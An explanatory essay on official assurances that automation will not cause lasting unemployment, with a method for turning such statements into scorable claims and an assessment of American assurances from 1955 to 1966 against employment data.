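# Government Assurances About Automation and Jobs, Scored Against What Happened

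## What governments have said about automation and jobs

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do for pay. Since the 1950s, governments in the United States and Europe, and the expert bodies they appoint, have repeatedly told the public that automation will not cause lasting mass unemployment and that workers who lose their jobs to it will get help moving into new ones. Officials now say much the same about artificial intelligence (AI). Enough time has passed to compare the older claims with employment and unemployment figures and with what happened to the workers concerned.

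Governments tend to talk about automation when jobs are already scarce. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, observe that worry about technology has often surfaced when economic growth was weak, as in the Great Depression. A president facing unemployed voters has to say something about machines, but few economists in the past two hundred years have supported banning them. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, trace the argument against bans to Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist with experience of the cotton industry. Say argued that a country that banned a machine would lose its trade to a country that allowed it, and would lose the jobs anyway. He granted that displaced workers would suffer in the meantime, and suggested that governments employ them on canals, roads and churches.

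In 1819, the English economist David Ricardo, then a member of Parliament, claimed that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he published a chapter conceding that it could, and that workers' fears had a sound basis in economics. He still opposed discouraging machinery, arguing that capital would move abroad. A government that accepts this reasoning can promise only that jobs will come later and that workers will get help until then.

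### Assurances, warnings, projections and exposure estimates

Most writers credit the phrase "technological unemployment" to the British economist John Maynard Keynes, whose essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) made it famous. Küsters and Schneider found an earlier use, by the American economist Sumner Slichter in the *New Republic* in February 1928. Slichter had looked at falling employment in factories and on the railways, and predicted that the problem "will be with us permanently". Keynes used the phrase for unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

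Slichter's sentence is a warning, meaning a public prediction that automation will cause large job losses. Keynes's resembles an assurance, which is a statement to the public that automation will not cause some harm to workers, or that somebody will manage the harm. Strictly, though, an assurance comes from a government or a body it appointed. Keynes did not say how long "temporary" would be, and many later assurances also give no duration.

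Projections resemble predictions but commit their makers to less, because they hold only if their assumptions come true. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's main source of employment figures, projected that the country would have 175.2 million jobs in 2034, up from 170.0 million in 2024. That is growth of 3.1 percent, compared with 13.0 percent in the decade before. One of the Bureau's assumptions is that the economy will be near full employment in 2034. A minister therefore cannot use the figure as evidence that automation will not cause mass unemployment, because the projection already assumes there will be none that year.

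Exposure estimates are even further from being forecasts. They estimate how much of an occupation's work a technology could do. They don't account for whether employers will buy the technology, what it will cost, how customers will respond or what else the workers might do with their time. Headlines that report exposed jobs as lost jobs leave out all of these factors.

### How a job can lose tasks without disappearing

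A machine usually takes over only some of the tasks in a job. Economists often illustrate this with the bank teller, and politicians have used the same example to support opposite conclusions.

The first automated teller machine (ATM) in the United States was installed in a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969, according to *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), on the blog Conversable Economist. Using ATMs to hand out cash is an example of substitution, the use of technology to do tasks that workers used to do for pay. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs* (Autor, 2015), drawing on research by the economist James Bessen, reports that US teller employment still rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The number of ATMs quadrupled between 1995 and 2010.

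The average urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, according to the trade site ATM Marketplace. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent, partly encouraged by looser banking rules. Together, the two changes (0.65 × 1.43) put urban teller employment in 2004 at about 93 percent of its 1988 level, so the new branches made up for most of the loss.

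The remaining tellers counted less cash and sold more credit cards, loans and investment products, with computer systems to help them. The technology augmented these tellers, meaning that it left them in their jobs and raised what they could produce. Autor explains the gain with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a process where one bad step ruins the whole product, doing the last step well is worth more when all the other steps are more reliable. If machines do the other steps, the person doing the last one becomes more valuable.

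The person who holds a job now may not be the one who held it before. Displacement means particular workers losing their jobs, whatever happens to total employment. A teller who counted notes quickly but was bad at selling loans could lose their job in a year when banks were hiring tellers. Autor also warns against treating the bank teller case as typical.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects on its *Tellers* page that teller jobs will fall 13 percent, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. Customers now deposit cheques with their phones, and banks are closing branches. ATMs made branches cheaper to run, but online banking removes much of the reason to have them.

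So the choice of dates decides what the example proves. President Obama, in a June 2011 interview, used ATMs to show how businesses had learned to manage with far fewer workers, at a time when teller employment was still close to its height. Vice President J. D. Vance, talking about AI with the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025, said that the country had more tellers than when the ATM was created. Measured from 1970, that is right: the University of Michigan's Ford School, in *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, puts the number then at just under 300,000. Measured from 1980, it is wrong by something like 160,000 jobs. (The counts come from different series and do not match exactly. The Ford School has about 600,000 tellers in 2010, where Autor has 550,000.)

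### How work comes back, and to whom

Many warnings about automation assume that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Economists call this the lump-of-labour fallacy, and Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* warned students against it for decades. Lost work can return through three main channels, but each depends on conditions that may not hold.

Automation can create jobs most directly by lowering prices. If a machine cuts the cost of a product and competition leads firms to pass on the saving, customers buy more, and the industry needs workers to supply the extra sales. Whether employment in the industry rises or falls overall depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. If labour is the only cost, wages stay the same, and prices fall in step with costs, then multiplying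 output per worker by A multiplies employment by A^(ε − 1). Doubling output per worker therefore raises employment by 41 percent when ε is 1.5 and cuts it by 29 percent when ε is 0.5. In American farming, employment fell. Autor notes that agriculture employed 41 percent of the US workforce in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, as households spent a shrinking share of their income on food.

Those households had money left over, and spending it elsewhere created demand in other industries. Cars eliminated much of the work of blacksmiths and stable hands in the 1920s, while motels and fast-food restaurants opened along the roads. People could in principle have used the whole gain to work less. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but very few chose to.

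This channel works only if somebody spends the money. Aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services, largely determines how many workers employers want in the short run. For this reason, the 1966 US commission on automation thought demand affected unemployment far more than technology did. The gains can also go to too few people. Autor cites models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which a rapid rise in robot productivity enriches current owners of capital and leaves later generations worse off, unless a government taxes capital to spread the gains.

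New kinds of work are the third channel and the hardest to predict, because the jobs do not exist yet. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and found that most Americans now work in job specialties introduced since 1940. A later summary from the same team, MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work*, reports that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. Because the two figures count from different years, the gap between them does not prove that new work is appearing more slowly. Better evidence of a slowdown comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which splits changes in labour demand into a displacement effect, from machines taking over tasks, and a reinstatement effect, from new tasks that need people. It attributes slower US employment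 growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The paper infers this from industry data rather than observing the tasks directly, but it is a serious objection to any assurance that treats replacement jobs as automatic.

None of these channels necessarily returns work to the person who lost it. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a scene in James Joyce's *Ulysses* in which Leopold Bloom watches a man switching tram tracks by hand, imagines a device that would do it, and reflects that the man would lose his job and "another fellow" would get one making the device. If a factory lays off 1,000 machinists in one town and firms elsewhere hire 1,200 nurses and programmers, total employment rises by 200, but all the machinists may still be out of work. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who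 was generally enthusiastic about innovation, conceded in 1939 that displaced workers often waited a long time for a new job and often found it less skilled than the old one.

An assurance about total employment and a complaint about machinists' jobs can therefore both be correct. Küsters and Schneider propose labels to distinguish such claims. They count displaced workers as technologically unemployed only if those workers don't find new jobs immediately. They call a rise in the national unemployment rate due to technology "aggregate" technological unemployment, and a loss confined to one trade "occupational". Without these labels, they point out, the same finding about one trade can be taken as proof that technological unemployment happened or that it did not.

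### What the common statistics leave out

Officials who want to show that automation has done no harm usually cite the unemployment rate, the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) who have no job. The long-run record supports them, since Autor sees no apparent upward trend in the US rate. But the rate excludes people who have given up looking for work. Akst reports that the proportion of American men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, though early retirement accounts for some of that. The rate also does not show whether people have moved into worse jobs. Akst cites calculations by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for those who had not finished high school. Akst attributes these losses to some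 mixture of trade, technology and greater competition for jobs, and the unemployment rate does not help separate these causes.

The participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It reflects the men who stopped looking if it is calculated for men alone, but in a combined figure, women entering paid work can hide them. The rate doesn't distinguish a 58-year-old welder who has given up on finding work from a colleague of the same age who retired by choice, and it also changes as the population ages or more young people study. Because people looking for work count as participants, millions can lose their jobs in a slump while the rate barely changes.

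Labour's share of income is the part of a country's income that goes to workers in pay and benefits, with the rest going to the owners of capital. It can reveal an effect of automation that employment figures miss, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework automation always lowers labour's share of an industry's income, even where higher productivity leads employers to want more workers. Workers' total pay can still rise while their share falls. If national income grows from 100 to 150 and labour's share drops from 65 to 60 percent, workers' total income rises from 65 to 90. The share also doesn't measure how many people have jobs or how pay is divided among them, since a chief executive's salary counts as labour income just as a cleaner's does. Finding out what happened to the machinists requires tracking them over time, which statistical agencies do much less often than they publish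 any of these three figures.

### The four periods

Governments have offered reassurance about automation in four periods. The first ran from about 1955 to 1966 in the United States, when automatic machinery and early computers alarmed unions and the press. It ended when the 1966 commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The second, in the late 1970s and 1980s, concerned microelectronics, which Western European governments debated while unemployment there was rising. Academic economists took less part in this debate; Küsters and Schneider find waves of journal interest in the 1930s and 1940s, in the 1960s and since the 2010s. The third period, from 2013 to 2020, began with new estimates of how many jobs computers and robots could do, and with widely read books such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In the fourth, now under way,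 officials tell workers that AI will assist rather than replace them. Most of the outcomes that could settle this claim are still to come.

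## Turning an assurance into a claim that can be scored

Few politicians phrase an assurance in a form that can be checked later. Making one checkable takes six steps: gather the statements, find the original wording, split it into separate claims, fix a measure with a place and a date, choose a simple forecast for comparison, and give a verdict. Warnings go through the same steps. Scorers should settle as much as they can before looking up what happened, because knowing the outcome can bias every choice.

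Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, measures how much giving in to that temptation can inflate a score. Gracia's software predicts which research topics will grow. When Gracia chose the best combination of methods after seeing the scores, 88 of its 120 picks were fast-growing topics, compared with 82 when the choice was made blind. Gracia's remedy is to fix the date, the list of candidates, the rule for the verdict and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the result. Someone scoring a speech from 1962 can't do this completely, since they already know roughly how the 1960s went, but they can write down the rules before looking up the figures, and publish both.

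### Gathering the statements

Most collections of old predictions about automation consist of mistakes. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes warnings from the 1920s to the 1980s and argues that labour markets adapted every time. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, covers automation decade by decade in the same spirit, and repeats without checking Henry Ford's claim that automation creates 100 jobs for each one it takes. Neither collection shows how often warnings fail, because neither collector looked for warnings that came true or assurances that didn't. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed the same habit in arguments about forecasting generally, where writers who think it works list old forecasts that look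 prescient and writers who doubt it list the bad misses.

Choosing which assurances to score by how things turned out is misleading even when every quotation is accurate. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters. One makes the best possible forecast each time. The other always adds 2.5 to that forecast, a large exaggeration when most outcomes lie between −2 and 2. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the exaggerator by 2.51. Over the highest 5 percent of outcomes alone, the exaggerator appears better, missing by 1.16 on average while the good forecaster misses by 1.35.

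People who judge forecasters only after a disaster will prefer whoever always predicts disaster. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this encourages forecasters to exaggerate, because nobody checks the warning if the disaster doesn't come. Collections of failed warnings have the opposite bias and make people who always reassure look more accurate than they are.

Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting forecasts by what the forecaster said, never by what happened. For assurances, that means choosing the sources and years first, such as every presidential news conference from 1955 to 1966 that mentions automation, and scoring everything in them. The resulting list is long and repetitive. A shorter list of prominent statements has the advantage of covering what the public heard, but some warnings became prominent only because they failed. If nearly every entry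 gets the same verdict, or if a collection has warnings but no assurances from the same years, somebody has probably selected by outcome.

A complete list of statements still misses harms that no official mentioned. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) scored 81 forecasts from the 1990s and acknowledged a similar gap, since they did not count technologies that arrived but that no one had forecast. A scorer of assurances should therefore also list the period's large job losses and note which ones no statement covered.

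### Finding the wording and splitting it

On 14 February 1962 a reporter told President Kennedy that the Labor Department estimated machines were replacing about 1.8 million jobholders a year. Kennedy offered an assurance in his answer, saying, "If our economy is moving forward, we can absorb this 1,800,000" (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). A few sentences later he called maintaining full employment "the major domestic challenge". ITIF quotes only this gloomier part of the answer and omits the words "of the sixties", which gave the sentence its date.

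Press reports are evidence of what the public heard, but only a transcript shows what the speaker committed to. A quoted fragment with no date suggests that someone has shortened the original. The full wording may also not be a prediction. Pessimists Archive quotes President Eisenhower saying in 1955 that fears of automation had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless". This is a claim about the past, so anyone who scores it as a forecast should say that they are interpreting it as one.

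Kennedy's answer contains several claims, which could come out differently:

- On total employment, a growing economy can absorb the 1.8 million.
- On pace, the country needs 25,000 new jobs every week for ten years, to cover both displaced workers and people entering the labour market.
- On occupations and industries, some will see special unemployment, as steel and coal already had.
- On displaced workers, the economy can absorb "a good many of these men and women", which is weaker than absorbing all of them.
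- On help, the problem will need a good deal of attention. Kennedy (1962), in *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation*, a month earlier, had called it as important as any problem the country faced, and named no programme there either.

Splitting the answer also shows that its figures conflict. At 25,000 a week, the country would gain 1.3 million jobs a year, fewer than the 1.8 million that machines were supposedly replacing, even before counting new entrants to the workforce. A scorer has to decide which figure to test.

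Splitting an assurance into separate claims can multiply the easy ones. A speech with four safe sentences and one risky one would score 80 percent even if the risky one failed. Scorers should report each kind of claim separately, without averaging them together. They should also merge repeated claims, as Kott and Perconti did with similar forecasts from several writers.

### Fixing the measure, the place and the date

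The counting rule can change the score a lot. Kott and Perconti got an accuracy of 0.76 when they averaged their experts' ratings, 0.81 when they counted as correct every forecast that was at least half right, and 0.89 under the loosest rule, which counted every forecast that had pointed to a line of research still active and advancing.

A measure has to be able to detect the harm the claim is about. ITIF answers decades of warnings with a single figure, a US unemployment rate "just a tick above 4 percent". That figure covers one country at one moment, so it can't settle a claim about the 1960s and is almost no help in judging one about coal miners. Claims about total employment need a national figure, claims about an occupation need a count of its workers, claims about displaced workers need records of the same people over time, and claims about a mining town need figures for that town.

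Few assurances come with a date. Undated claims can all be scored at the same intervals after they were made, such as five and ten years. Claims that do give a date can be allowed some leeway. Fye and colleagues, in a 2013 assessment that Kott and Perconti describe, counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time span from the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could be six years early or late.

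Leeway on the target date protects a forecaster from being marked down for a recession in the target year. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999), a history of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections, reports that two sets of them missed total employment by 4.4 and 5.6 percent. Both would have been within 1 percent of employment two years before the target. But a scorer who searches neighbouring years for a better match will usually find one, so it is safer to average several years chosen beforehand.

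Sometimes the figures no longer exist in a comparable form. Carey and Kasunic, in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, could check only 64 of the 160 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected, largely because the census had changed its job categories. The bureau later left occupations out of one evaluation entirely for the same reason. Statisticians are likely to redefine occupations that technology has reshaped, so these may drop out more often than others. A scorer should report how many claims were lost this way.

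### Two examples in which the measure changes the verdict

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, BLS projects 105,000, and employment falls to 95,000. Rosenthal uses this case to show how hard it is to call a projection good or poor. The percent error in level is the gap between projected and actual employment as a percentage of actual employment, here 10,000 ÷ 95,000, or 10.5 percent. That looks respectable, since Carey and Kasunic's 64 occupations had an average error of 22.4 percent. Yet the direction was wrong, and anyone who trained for the job expecting growth got bad advice. (The fall might not even be real. Carey and Kasunic note that a survey estimate of 50,000 workers had a standard error of about 6,700.)

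Carey and Kasunic's example compares psychologists with cabinetmakers. BLS expected the number of psychologists to grow quickly, and it grew far faster than expected. BLS expected hardly any growth in the number of cabinetmakers, but it grew moderately.

| | Start | Projected | Actual | Error in level | Error if nothing had changed | Share of actual change projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
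| Invented occupation | 100,000 | 105,000 | 95,000 | 10.5% | 5.3% | Wrong direction |
| Cabinetmakers | 70,000 | 72,700 | 85,000 | 14.5% | 17.6% | 18% |
| Psychologists | 33,200 | 56,000 | 106,000 | 47.2% | 68.7% | 31% |

The cabinetmakers' projection is much better when scored on level, but the psychologists' projection is better when scored on change, because it predicted 31 percent of the increase and the cabinetmakers' predicted 18 percent. The share of the change that a projection predicts equals one minus the ratio of its error in level to the error from assuming that nothing changes. For psychologists, this is 1 − 47.2/68.7 = 0.31. Scoring change therefore compares a projection with a forecast of no change. In the invented occupation, the projection was twice as far off as that forecast.

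Carey and Kasunic thought both scores mattered, and that level was particularly important for estimating how many retiring workers employers would need to replace. Assurances should be scored first on direction, because listeners act on it, and then on the share of change. Scoring on level makes any claim about an occupation that barely changed in size look more accurate than it was.

### Choosing a naive baseline

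A naive baseline is a forecast made by a simple rule, which a real forecast ought to beat. Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, used two. One keeps the latest known figure unchanged, and the other repeats the change over the previous 12 years for the next 12. Keeping the figure unchanged suits a rate with no long-run trend, such as US unemployment, while repeating the past change suits totals that grow with the population.

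The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In Carey and Kasunic's evaluation, the BLS projections were more accurate than a forecast of "no change" in 45 of 64 occupations, but less accurate than a straight line drawn through past figures in 46 of 64.

A baseline that nearly everybody beats is too weak. Rosenthal reports that BLS always got the direction right for broad groups of occupations, but calls this "no major feat" because every group except farming grew in every period. An official who promises that more Americans will be working in ten years is also likely to be right, because population growth usually raises the number of people working, whatever machines do. The share of adults with jobs is a harder test. For claims with no obvious baseline, a scorer can count how often the claim would have come true over earlier ten-year periods.

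### Giving the verdict

Each separate claim gets one of four verdicts:

- Held: the outcome matched the claim on the chosen measure, in the chosen place and by the chosen date. If the baseline would have been right too, the scorer notes that the claim was easy.
- Held in part: the direction was right but the size or timing was wrong, or the claim was right for only some of the groups it covered.
- Failed: the outcome contradicted the claim, or missed it by more than the margin set in advance.
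- Cannot be scored: the wording fits any outcome, the figures don't exist, or a stated condition never came about.

Somebody has to choose the margin, and Rosenthal admits that no clear statistical line separates a good projection from a poor one. If several people score independently, their disagreements will at least show where the rules are unclear. Kott and Perconti had between four and ten experts rate each forecast, allowed partial credit and settled disagreements case by case. Even so, 71 of their 81 final scores marked the forecast simply right or wrong. If most verdicts are "held in part", the scorer probably hasn't split the statements finely enough.

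### Scoring statements that contain an "if"

Many assurances take the form "jobs will be plentiful if demand is maintained". Scored as stated, such a claim can be tested only if demand is maintained; otherwise the verdict is "cannot be scored". The alternative is to drop the condition and score the claim as the public would have heard it, "jobs will be plentiful". Kott and Perconti did this with the forecasts they assessed. Where a writer had said that a technology might exist by 2020 if the research went well, they scored the statement that it would exist by 2020.

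Dropping the condition penalizes speakers who are honest about their assumptions, because they would score worse than speakers who bluster. Dropping it is fairest when the speaker controls the condition. A government that says jobs depend on demand can try to raise demand by cutting taxes or spending more, while a BLS economist can only assume a level of unemployment. It is sensible to give the verdicts with and without the condition side by side.

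An assurance that depends on sufficient demand can also be impossible to refute when scored as stated, if the only evidence that demand fell short is that jobs were scarce. The scorer therefore needs to measure demand by something other than jobs, such as growth in total spending, and decide beforehand how much is enough.

The BLS projection for 1980 shows how much the two verdicts can differ. It assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the actual rate was 7.1 percent. Employment still came within 2.2 percent of the projected level, at 97.3 million against 95.1 million, so a reader who ignored the assumption would call the projection a success. Carey and Kasunic found that two wrong assumptions had cancelled out, because BLS had also underestimated how many people, mainly women, would join the labour force. Correcting only the labour force figure would have made the projection 4.4 percent too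 high, and correcting only the unemployment rate would have made it 6.4 percent too low. Because unemployment was not 3 percent, the projection can't be scored as stated.

An unmet condition doesn't excuse every error, though. Stekler and Thomas separate errors in total employment from errors in how jobs are divided among groups. They measure the second kind with a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's projected and actual share. If a forecast puts half of all workers in factories and half in services, and the actual split is 40 and 60 percent, the index is 10. A slump that removed a tenth of the jobs in every group would leave the shares unchanged, so an official who got the shares wrong couldn't blame it. Real slumps hit factories harder than most services, so the separation is never perfect.

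### Deciding what caused the outcome

"Automation will not cause mass unemployment" is a claim about causes, so employment figures alone can't settle it. In 1927 the US Labor Secretary, James Davis, asked whether automatic machinery would bring "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment". Within a few years the country entered a decade of very high unemployment. ITIF still lists his remark as a false alarm, which is reasonable only if something other than machinery caused the Depression. Scoring an assurance like this therefore requires separate verdicts on whether mass unemployment occurred and whether automation caused it.

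Recessions also distort comparisons over shorter periods. BLS expected the number of operatives, mostly semi-skilled factory workers, to reach 15.4 million in 1980. The actual number was 14.5 million in 1979 and 13.8 million in 1980, after an oil shock had pushed the economy into a downturn. BLS later attributed part of the error in its 2008–2018 projections to an unusually slow recovery. Trade and government policy change at the same time as technology, and a national total reflects all of them.

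BLS projects an occupation's employment by multiplying the expected size of each industry by the occupation's share of that industry's workers, so an evaluator can see which part of a projection went wrong. BLS projected 480,000 telephone operators for 1980 and there were 299,000, mainly because operators' share of telephone company staff fell faster than BLS had expected, which is consistent with labour-saving equipment. It projected 337,000 bank tellers and there were 506,000, mainly because banking itself grew so fast. Shares also change when managers reorganise work, so a falling share is evidence of automation but not proof.

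A warning can also look false because people acted on it. If a minister warns that a new machine will put 50,000 dockers out of work, and the government then pays to retrain them before the machine arrives, the unemployment never appears because the warning worked, so it should not be marked "failed". But anyone whose warning failed can offer this excuse, so it needs evidence that the action was a response to the warning and was large enough to prevent the harm, and preferably that places which did nothing fared worse. The action must also have been capable of preventing the harm. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution told President Johnson that the economy might soon need far fewer workers, and asked for a guaranteed income. That would have supported people without jobs but would not have saved the jobs, so it could not explain why mass unemployment did not happen.

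Warnings that include "unless the government acts" are conditional statements and get two verdicts like the others. Assurances can also make the promised outcome less likely. If ministers believe that displaced workers will quickly find jobs, they have less reason to pay for retraining, and the workers may then do worse than the ministers promised.

### Words that fit any outcome

An official's statement that AI will "transform" nursing is true whether hospitals hire more nurses, dismiss half of them, or keep them all and change their paperwork. "Complement" sounds firmer, but economists mean only that the machine makes a worker's remaining tasks more valuable, though a worker may hear a promise to keep the job at the same pay. The higher value of those tasks would not protect a bank teller who was left with selling loans and was bad at it. A scorer can test any such verb by writing down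 the worst plausible outcome for workers and checking whether the sentence would still be true.

Old forecasts are also hard to score. Muehlhauser cites one from 1964 which said that by 2000 automation would have progressed from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks what would count as either. Most forecasters he studied also gave no probabilities, or used words such as "likely", so readers can't tell whether a forecast was a guess or a near-certainty.

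An official assurance in plain words can still be checked if the words stand for numerical ranges. In its 1972–73 career handbook for young people, BLS generally used "rapid" for growth of 30 to 39.9 percent over the decade, "moderate" for 15 to 29.9 percent and "slow" for 5 to 14.9 percent. Carey and Kasunic could therefore check its forecast of slow growth in the number of telephone operators, and found that the number had fallen by 29 percent.

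## Scoring the American assurances of 1955 to 1966

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US unemployment averaged 4.4 percent in 1955, when Congress held its first hearings on automation. It averaged 6.8 percent in 1958 and 6.7 percent in 1961, and was down to 3.8 percent in February 1966, when the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy*, the last big official report of the period. The verdict on an official statement from these years therefore depends on how long afterwards it is checked. Officials, economists and unions argued mainly about what had caused the high unemployment in the middle of the period.

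### The 1955 subcommittee

A congressional subcommittee under Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, heard more than twenty witnesses over nine days, including company presidents, union leaders and the Secretary of Labor. None opposed automation. The subcommittee set out 14 findings in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). It conceded that new industries such as electronics would themselves be highly automated and might not hire many people, but it expected plenty of related service jobs, such as television repairman and small-town garage mechanic.

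This held for total employment. The number of Americans with jobs rose from 62.2 million in 1955 to 71.1 million in 1965, even though factories had about 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Population growth makes that an easy test to pass, but the share of adults with jobs also hardly changed, from 56.7 percent in 1955 to 56.2 percent in 1965. Judged by unemployment, the assurance looks worse after five years, when the rate was 5.5 percent, than after ten, when it was 4.5 percent. The subcommittee had said that a significant recession could greatly magnify the pains of adjustment, and one began in 1957.

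The subcommittee also said that only "a relatively small, although conspicuous, fraction" of workers would be directly involved. It had earlier defined automation to include rapid technical advance and better know-how in general. By that definition the fraction was not small, because the number of farm workers alone fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964 while farm output rose. One witness had defined automation much more narrowly, as the automatic handling of parts between stages of production. The claim may well be right by that definition, but nobody counted the workers, so it cannot be scored.

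The subcommittee's gravest warning was about a shortage of workers. Nearly all the witnesses foresaw a shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled labour, and some industrialists expected a shortage of workers in general. Three years later, in 1958, one worker in fifteen was unemployed. Engineers may still have been scarce, so only the forecast of a general shortage was clearly wrong.

The subcommittee saw no need for broad new economic legislation, since the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to promoting high employment. Congress later passed a retraining law in 1962 and a large tax cut in 1964. The subcommittee had limited its advice to "this stage of the investigation", so the advice wasn't strictly a forecast, though a reader in 1955 could easily have taken it as one. The subcommittee also promised to review the subject regularly. A successor subcommittee published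 *New Views on Automation* in 1960, but it collects expert papers and has no official findings to compare with the 14 from 1955.

### Kennedy's committee and the promise to absorb the displaced

In January 1962 Kennedy received a report from a committee of union leaders, company heads and members of the public. The U.S. Senate hearing record *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) reprints it. The committee rejected the "too common assumption that continuing unemployment is an inherent cost of automation", but admitted that no one could work out from the available data how much unemployment automation had caused. Its reassurance depended on government and employers acting on a long list of recommendations.

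Two members thought even this was too gloomy. Arthur Burns, an economist who had advised President Eisenhower, knew of no evidence that technology was a major cause of recent unemployment, and complained that the report implied it was. Henry Ford II pointed out that productivity had recently grown more slowly than the post-war average, whereas a surge of automation should have made it grow faster. Five union leaders on the committee were more pessimistic than the report, and said unions would have to seek shorter working hours through bargaining and legislation if unemployment did not fall substantially soon.

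At the news conference a month later, Kennedy said that absorbing the 1.8 million workers displaced each year depended on growth and would require 25,000 new jobs a week for ten years. Employment rose from 66.7 million in 1962 to 82.2 million in 1972, or nearly 30,000 jobs a week. The committee had expected the labour force to grow by 13 million in those ten years, and it grew by more than 16 million. Unemployment was 5.5 percent in 1962 and 5.6 percent in 1972, so almost all of the extra people had found work. Output grew by about 4.5 percent a year in the first half of the 1960s, which met Kennedy's condition, so his claim held for total employment.

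The 1966 commission reported that 14.1 million Americans were unemployed at some point in 1964, and that between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. That is roughly 5 to 7 million people. If the Labor Department's estimate of 1.8 million was right, machines accounted for perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of these losses. These figures can't test Kennedy's weaker claim about the displaced workers themselves, because they don't track the people who lost their jobs.

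### The Triple Revolution

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) wrote to President Johnson that "a new era of production has begun". The first of its three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee said cybernation gave the economy "almost unlimited productive capacity" and needed less and less human labour. Life (1964) called the group "far-out thinkers" and said they had announced an imminent job crisis.

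The warning was wrong about both the need for labour and productive capacity. Employment rose from 69.3 million in 1964 to 77.9 million in 1969 and about 86 million in 1974. Unemployment was 3.5 percent in 1969 and 5.6 percent in 1974. Nearly unlimited capacity should have made output per hour jump, but outside farming it grew more slowly in the ten years after the memorandum than in the ten years before. The committee had written that the new era had already begun, so it is hard to defend the warning as merely early.

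### Weak demand or the wrong skills

Economists in and around the government disagreed more narrowly, about why unemployment had settled at a higher level after each recession since 1953. Few of them doubted that the economy would go on needing workers. The Council of Economic Advisers, the three economists who advise the president, blamed weak aggregate demand. In its view, federal taxes were taking too much spending out of the economy. Charles Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, thought that much of the problem was structural, meaning that the unemployed lacked the skills employers wanted.

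Both sides made predictions in the autumn of 1963, before Congress cut taxes by about $14 billion a year. The Council told a Senate subcommittee that the cut would raise demand to a level consistent with 4 percent unemployment, and that unemployment would fall most sharply among teenagers, Black workers and the less skilled, where it was highest. Killingsworth supported the cut but called it a one-legged ladder. He expected unemployment to fall to perhaps a little below 5 percent before employers ran short of highly trained people, with most of the benefit going to workers who were already doing well.

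Killingsworth scored these predictions in April 1965, in testimony printed in the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). In the year after the cut, unemployment had fallen from 5.4 to 4.8 percent, less than half of the promised fall. Teenage unemployment had stayed at 14.5 percent. The Black rate had fallen, but the white rate had fallen proportionally more. He added that the Council had earlier predicted 4 percent unemployment by mid-1963, when the rate was 5.6 percent, and called the Council's persistence a "triumph of faith over experience".

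Killingsworth had scored too soon. He said that nearly all informed observers expected unemployment to be higher later in 1965, but it fell to 4.4 percent by July and 4.0 percent by the following January. The Council had not given a date for its 4 percent figure, which is one reason to set fixed scoring intervals in advance.

The Vietnam War makes it hard to credit the tax cut with the whole fall in unemployment. President Johnson announced a large increase in American troops on 28 July 1965, so about 1.0 of the 1.4 points came before the main build-up. The rate of 4.4 percent that month lay about midway between the two predictions. After that, military spending added to demand, and the armed forces grew by about 900,000 between 1965 and 1968, which took young men out of the civilian labour market. Unemployment averaged 3.5 percent in 1969. This supports the Council's general view that more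 demand could push unemployment below 4 percent, but it doesn't show that the tax cut alone would have done so.

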